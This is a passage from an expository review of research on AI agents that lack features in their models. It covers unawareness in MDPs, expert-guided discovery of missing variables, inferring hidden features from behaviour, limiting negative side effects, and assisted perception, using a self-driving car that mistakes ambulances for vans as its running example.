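The delivery robot had a list of unused features to choose from, but an agent that is unaware of a feature has no such list. Like the car from the simulator, it can't assign the missing feature even a small probability.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, studied the problem mainly for unknown actions. Their agent knows that it may be missing something, and it has a special "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new action. Let $D(1,t)$ be the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds, given that one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts failed. If no single attempt is certain to succeed, the agent can learn to act almost optimally in general only when

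$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t)=\infty .$$

For example, if the chance on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the sum is infinite, and the probability that 99 attempts all fail is 1%. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$, the sum is finite, and the probability that all attempts fail is 50.5% after 99 attempts and stays above a half however long the agent continues.

Halpern and colleagues regard unknown states as less of a problem, since an agent that arrives in a new state can start learning about it. This assumes that the agent can tell the state is new. A car that represents an ambulance as a white van has no indication that it is in an unfamiliar state.

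An expert can provide that sign. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, describe an agent that starts without some of the variables and actions it needs. When it performs badly enough, an expert tells it that another action would have been better in the last step. The expert doesn't list the circumstances, so the agent provisionally applies the advice to every situation that looks the same. This can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the real states $s_1$ and $s_2$ look identical to the agent, and the expert's advice implies that

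$$Q^{*}(s_1,a) > Q^{*}(s_1,a') \quad\text{and}\quad Q^{*}(s_2,a) < Q^{*}(s_2,a').$$

An expert may recommend different actions in two situations that the agent represents as the same state. The agent cannot follow both recommendations without telling the situations apart, so it asks the expert which variable differed and adds it to its representation. For example, the expert might tell a self-driving car that it should have pulled over for one white vehicle and driven on for another, then explain that only the first had emergency markings.

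The agent also asks a question when the variables it knows can't explain its rewards. An unexpected −100 after a long run of +1 would come too late to prevent the car's mistake, but it would prompt the car to ask what it had missed.

When the agent learns of a new variable, it discards its old counts, which lack values for that variable, but keeps its earlier conclusions as a starting point. In the experiments, it initially assigned a 90% probability that the new variable had no influence on a given part of the model, and revised this as data came in.

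In one test, a robot fetched coffee and got wet in the rain if it had no umbrella. It began with one of the six variables and one of the four actions. In the other, a factory task, the agent began with one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions. In both tests, the agent learned to act optimally, and faster than a version that started over after each discovery. When the expert tolerated larger losses, the coffee robot usually never discovered that it could pick up an umbrella, because staying dry added little reward. This fits the paper's guarantee, which is only that the agent's long-run loss will fall to the level the expert tolerates.

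The expert in these tests never made a mistake. If an expert judges the same apparent situation 20 times and each judgement has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance of at least one error. An error would contradict the other judgements and could lead the agent to add an irrelevant variable. The delivery robot's method tolerates occasional errors, but it would also dismiss a correct judgement about a rare ambulance as an error. The agent of Innes and Lascarides needs only one ambulance to detect a contradiction, but it can't tell whether a missing variable or an expert's error caused it. Neither method suits a rare distinction judged by a fallible person, a combination that is probably common in driving.

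Innes and Lascarides also assume that the agent can observe a variable as soon as it knows the variable exists. But a car without a microphone would gain little from learning about sirens, because it couldn't hear them.

### Inferring a feature from someone else's choices

An observer can sometimes detect a missing feature without any feedback on its own actions. Unhelkar and Shah (2018), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making without Complete State Specification*, consider an observer that predicts another agent's actions without knowing everything that influences them. For instance, a passenger's location in a railway station doesn't by itself explain why they sometimes go east and sometimes west, because the choice depends on their destination.

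The observer uses records of states and actions to look for hidden conditions under which the agent follows different policies, and to estimate how these conditions change over time. Its statistical model doesn't fix the number of conditions in advance. If one condition is enough to explain the behaviour, the observer concludes that no feature is missing.

Observation alone often can't show which explanation of a person's behaviour is right. Suppose Alice switches between travelling to work and travelling home, while Bob switches between travelling towards the city centre and away from it. If Alice crosses the city to get to work, and Bob goes to the centre and then out the other side, their journeys can be identical. The observer therefore asks questions such as "Can the hidden condition change when you take this action at this station?" The person can answer without knowing how the observer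 labels the conditions.

The observer picks the question it expects to leave the least uncertainty. If four explanations are equally likely, it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A question leaves 1 bit if two of the explanations imply "yes", and 1.19 bits on average if only one does.

In ten simulated trials on a line with five stations, this method needed 1.7 questions on average to find the right explanation among candidates that included it, compared with 3.0 for random questions. When the observer had to generate the candidates itself, asking up to four questions reduced its errors about when the hidden condition could change. These errors fell from 4.7 state–action pairs to 1.6, and from 7.1 to 4.1 for a simulated factory robot. The observer detected a hidden feature in every trial, but every trial contained one, so the tests don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

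The method can't determine what the hidden feature means. A self-driving car that watched other drivers might infer that they respond in two ways to white vehicles, but a person would still have to work out that the difference was whether the vehicle was an ambulance. The car's inference is enough to show an engineer where to look.

### Limiting harm while the model stays incomplete

Sometimes an agent has to keep working before anyone can complete its model. Saisubramanian and colleagues study negative side effects, the unwanted effects an agent's actions have besides the intended ones. For example, a robot pushing a box across a room may dirty a rug because its designers left the rug out of its model.

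*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) adds a second objective without changing the robot's model of its main task. The robot learns a penalty for side effects from approvals, corrections or demonstrations, or by exploring. It then looks for the plan with the smallest penalty among those that do almost as well at the main task. The permitted loss on the main task is called the slack, $\delta$. If crossing the rug takes 20 seconds and going around it takes 26, avoiding the rug altogether requires a slack of at least 6 seconds. If the detour took ten times as long, the owner might prefer to let the robot cross the rug and clean it afterward.

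With a discount factor $\gamma$, the robot may give up at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ at each decision. Losing that much every time adds up to

$$(1-\gamma)\delta\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\delta .$$

The approach assumes that side effects correlate with features the robot already represents, such as its location in the room. It also puts the main task first, so Saisubramanian and colleagues do not recommend it where a side effect could endanger people. For example, a car should not block an ambulance just because pulling over would take longer than its slack allows. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to side effects that arise when several agents act together.

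If the robot's representation is too poor to learn the penalty, a person can change the surroundings instead. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) calls this environment shaping. The robot shares examples of its planned movements, and a person makes small changes, such as rolling up the rug, that prevent the damage without interfering with the task. The paper mentions that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. Similarly, a separate lane for ambulances would mean the car no longer needed the distinction it can't make, but a city is much harder to rearrange than a warehouse.

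### Correcting a person's picture of the world

People can't install new features in their own perception, but a machine can change what they see. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, designed an assistant that estimates the true state and then chooses what to show a person so that the person arrives at the same estimate. If $b$ is the assistant's belief about the state and $\hat b_H(\tilde o)$ is the belief it expects the person to form after seeing $\tilde o$, it chooses

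$$\tilde o^{*}=\arg\min_{\tilde o} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b\,\|\,\hat b_H(\tilde o)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the second belief is from the first. Suppose the assistant knows exactly where a person with impaired vision is standing and can mention one nearby object. The divergence is 2 bits if the assistant mentions a plant that could be in any of four places, and zero if it mentions a computer that exists in only one place and the person knows where it is.

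To find out what a person knows, the assistant records their actions on tasks whose goals it learns afterwards. It then searches for a way of interpreting the observations that would make those actions sensible. This resembles the Generative Error Model, but the assistant uses the result to change the display. It doesn't need to know the person's current goal, because it corrects only their picture of the situation and leaves the decision to them.

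Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks. In a driving game with delayed images, it replaced each outdated image with a prediction of the current one, and players scored much higher. In a navigation task, the researchers left some objects off the map they gave people. The assistant learned that mentioning those objects didn't help and described familiar landmarks instead, so people reached their goals sooner. When people had to recognise handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time, their accuracy was only slightly higher when the assistant chose the rows (74.2%) than when the rows came in random order (71.7%).

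In the fourth task, people had to keep a lunar lander upright. They tended to underestimate its tilt, so the assistant exaggerated the tilt shown on the indicator by an amount it learned for each player. The players then kept the lander more level. In the lander and navigation tasks, though, everyone played with the full assistant last, so practice may account for part of the gain. Reddy and colleagues argue against this, pointing out that performance improved sharply when the assistance began.

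An exaggerated indicator gives a false reading, so a pilot who has learned to correct for their own bias might now overcorrect. Reddy and colleagues assume that people's perception stays the same, but they report that adaptation usually helped in practice. The assistant's own estimate also has to be better than the person's, because an assistant that represents an ambulance as a van can't show the person that it's an ambulance.

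### The price of a finer representation

Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. The coffee task has 256 combinations of state and action, while the factory task has 774,144. A learner that needed ten observations of each combination would need 2,560 for the first task and about 7.7 million for the second. Innes and Lascarides's agent avoids most of this data collection by learning which variables affect which outcomes, but it still needs data to learn that.

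A long list of candidates also makes it easier to add the wrong feature. Suppose a robot has ten responses from a supervisor and 500 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. The chance that at least one feature predicts all ten responses perfectly is 62%. With 20 responses, it falls to about 0.1%. Testing candidates on held-back data guards against these coincidences, but Basich and colleagues warn that too strict a test may reject a feature that matters in only a few states. The greedy selection of features for shared control has the same weakness.

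A new feature can also expose a further gap. Suppose 94% of closed doors are light, and a supervisor approves all of those but only half of the heavy ones. The overall approval rate is 97%, which looks consistent. Once the robot distinguishes heavy doors from light ones, the supervisor's responses at heavy doors look random. This is useful because it shows that the robot needs another feature to explain them. Basich and colleagues remark that adding a feature never makes a consistent state inconsistent, but this is true only because they count the parts of a divided state as new states.

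Any change to a working system can introduce errors elsewhere. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that redesigning an agent's rewards may make it worse at its main task or create new risks, so engineers have to evaluate the whole system again before using it. Waymo's school-bus violations, for example, followed a software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' actions.

Replaying old failures isn't enough to check a repair. Suppose engineers teach the car to recognise ambulance markings and test it on every ambulance it previously blocked. It may pass every test but also pull over for ambulances returning to base with their lights off. The car can now distinguish ambulances from vans, but not ambulances on a call from those off duty or returning to base. The engineers will notice this only if they also test it on ambulances that aren't on a call.
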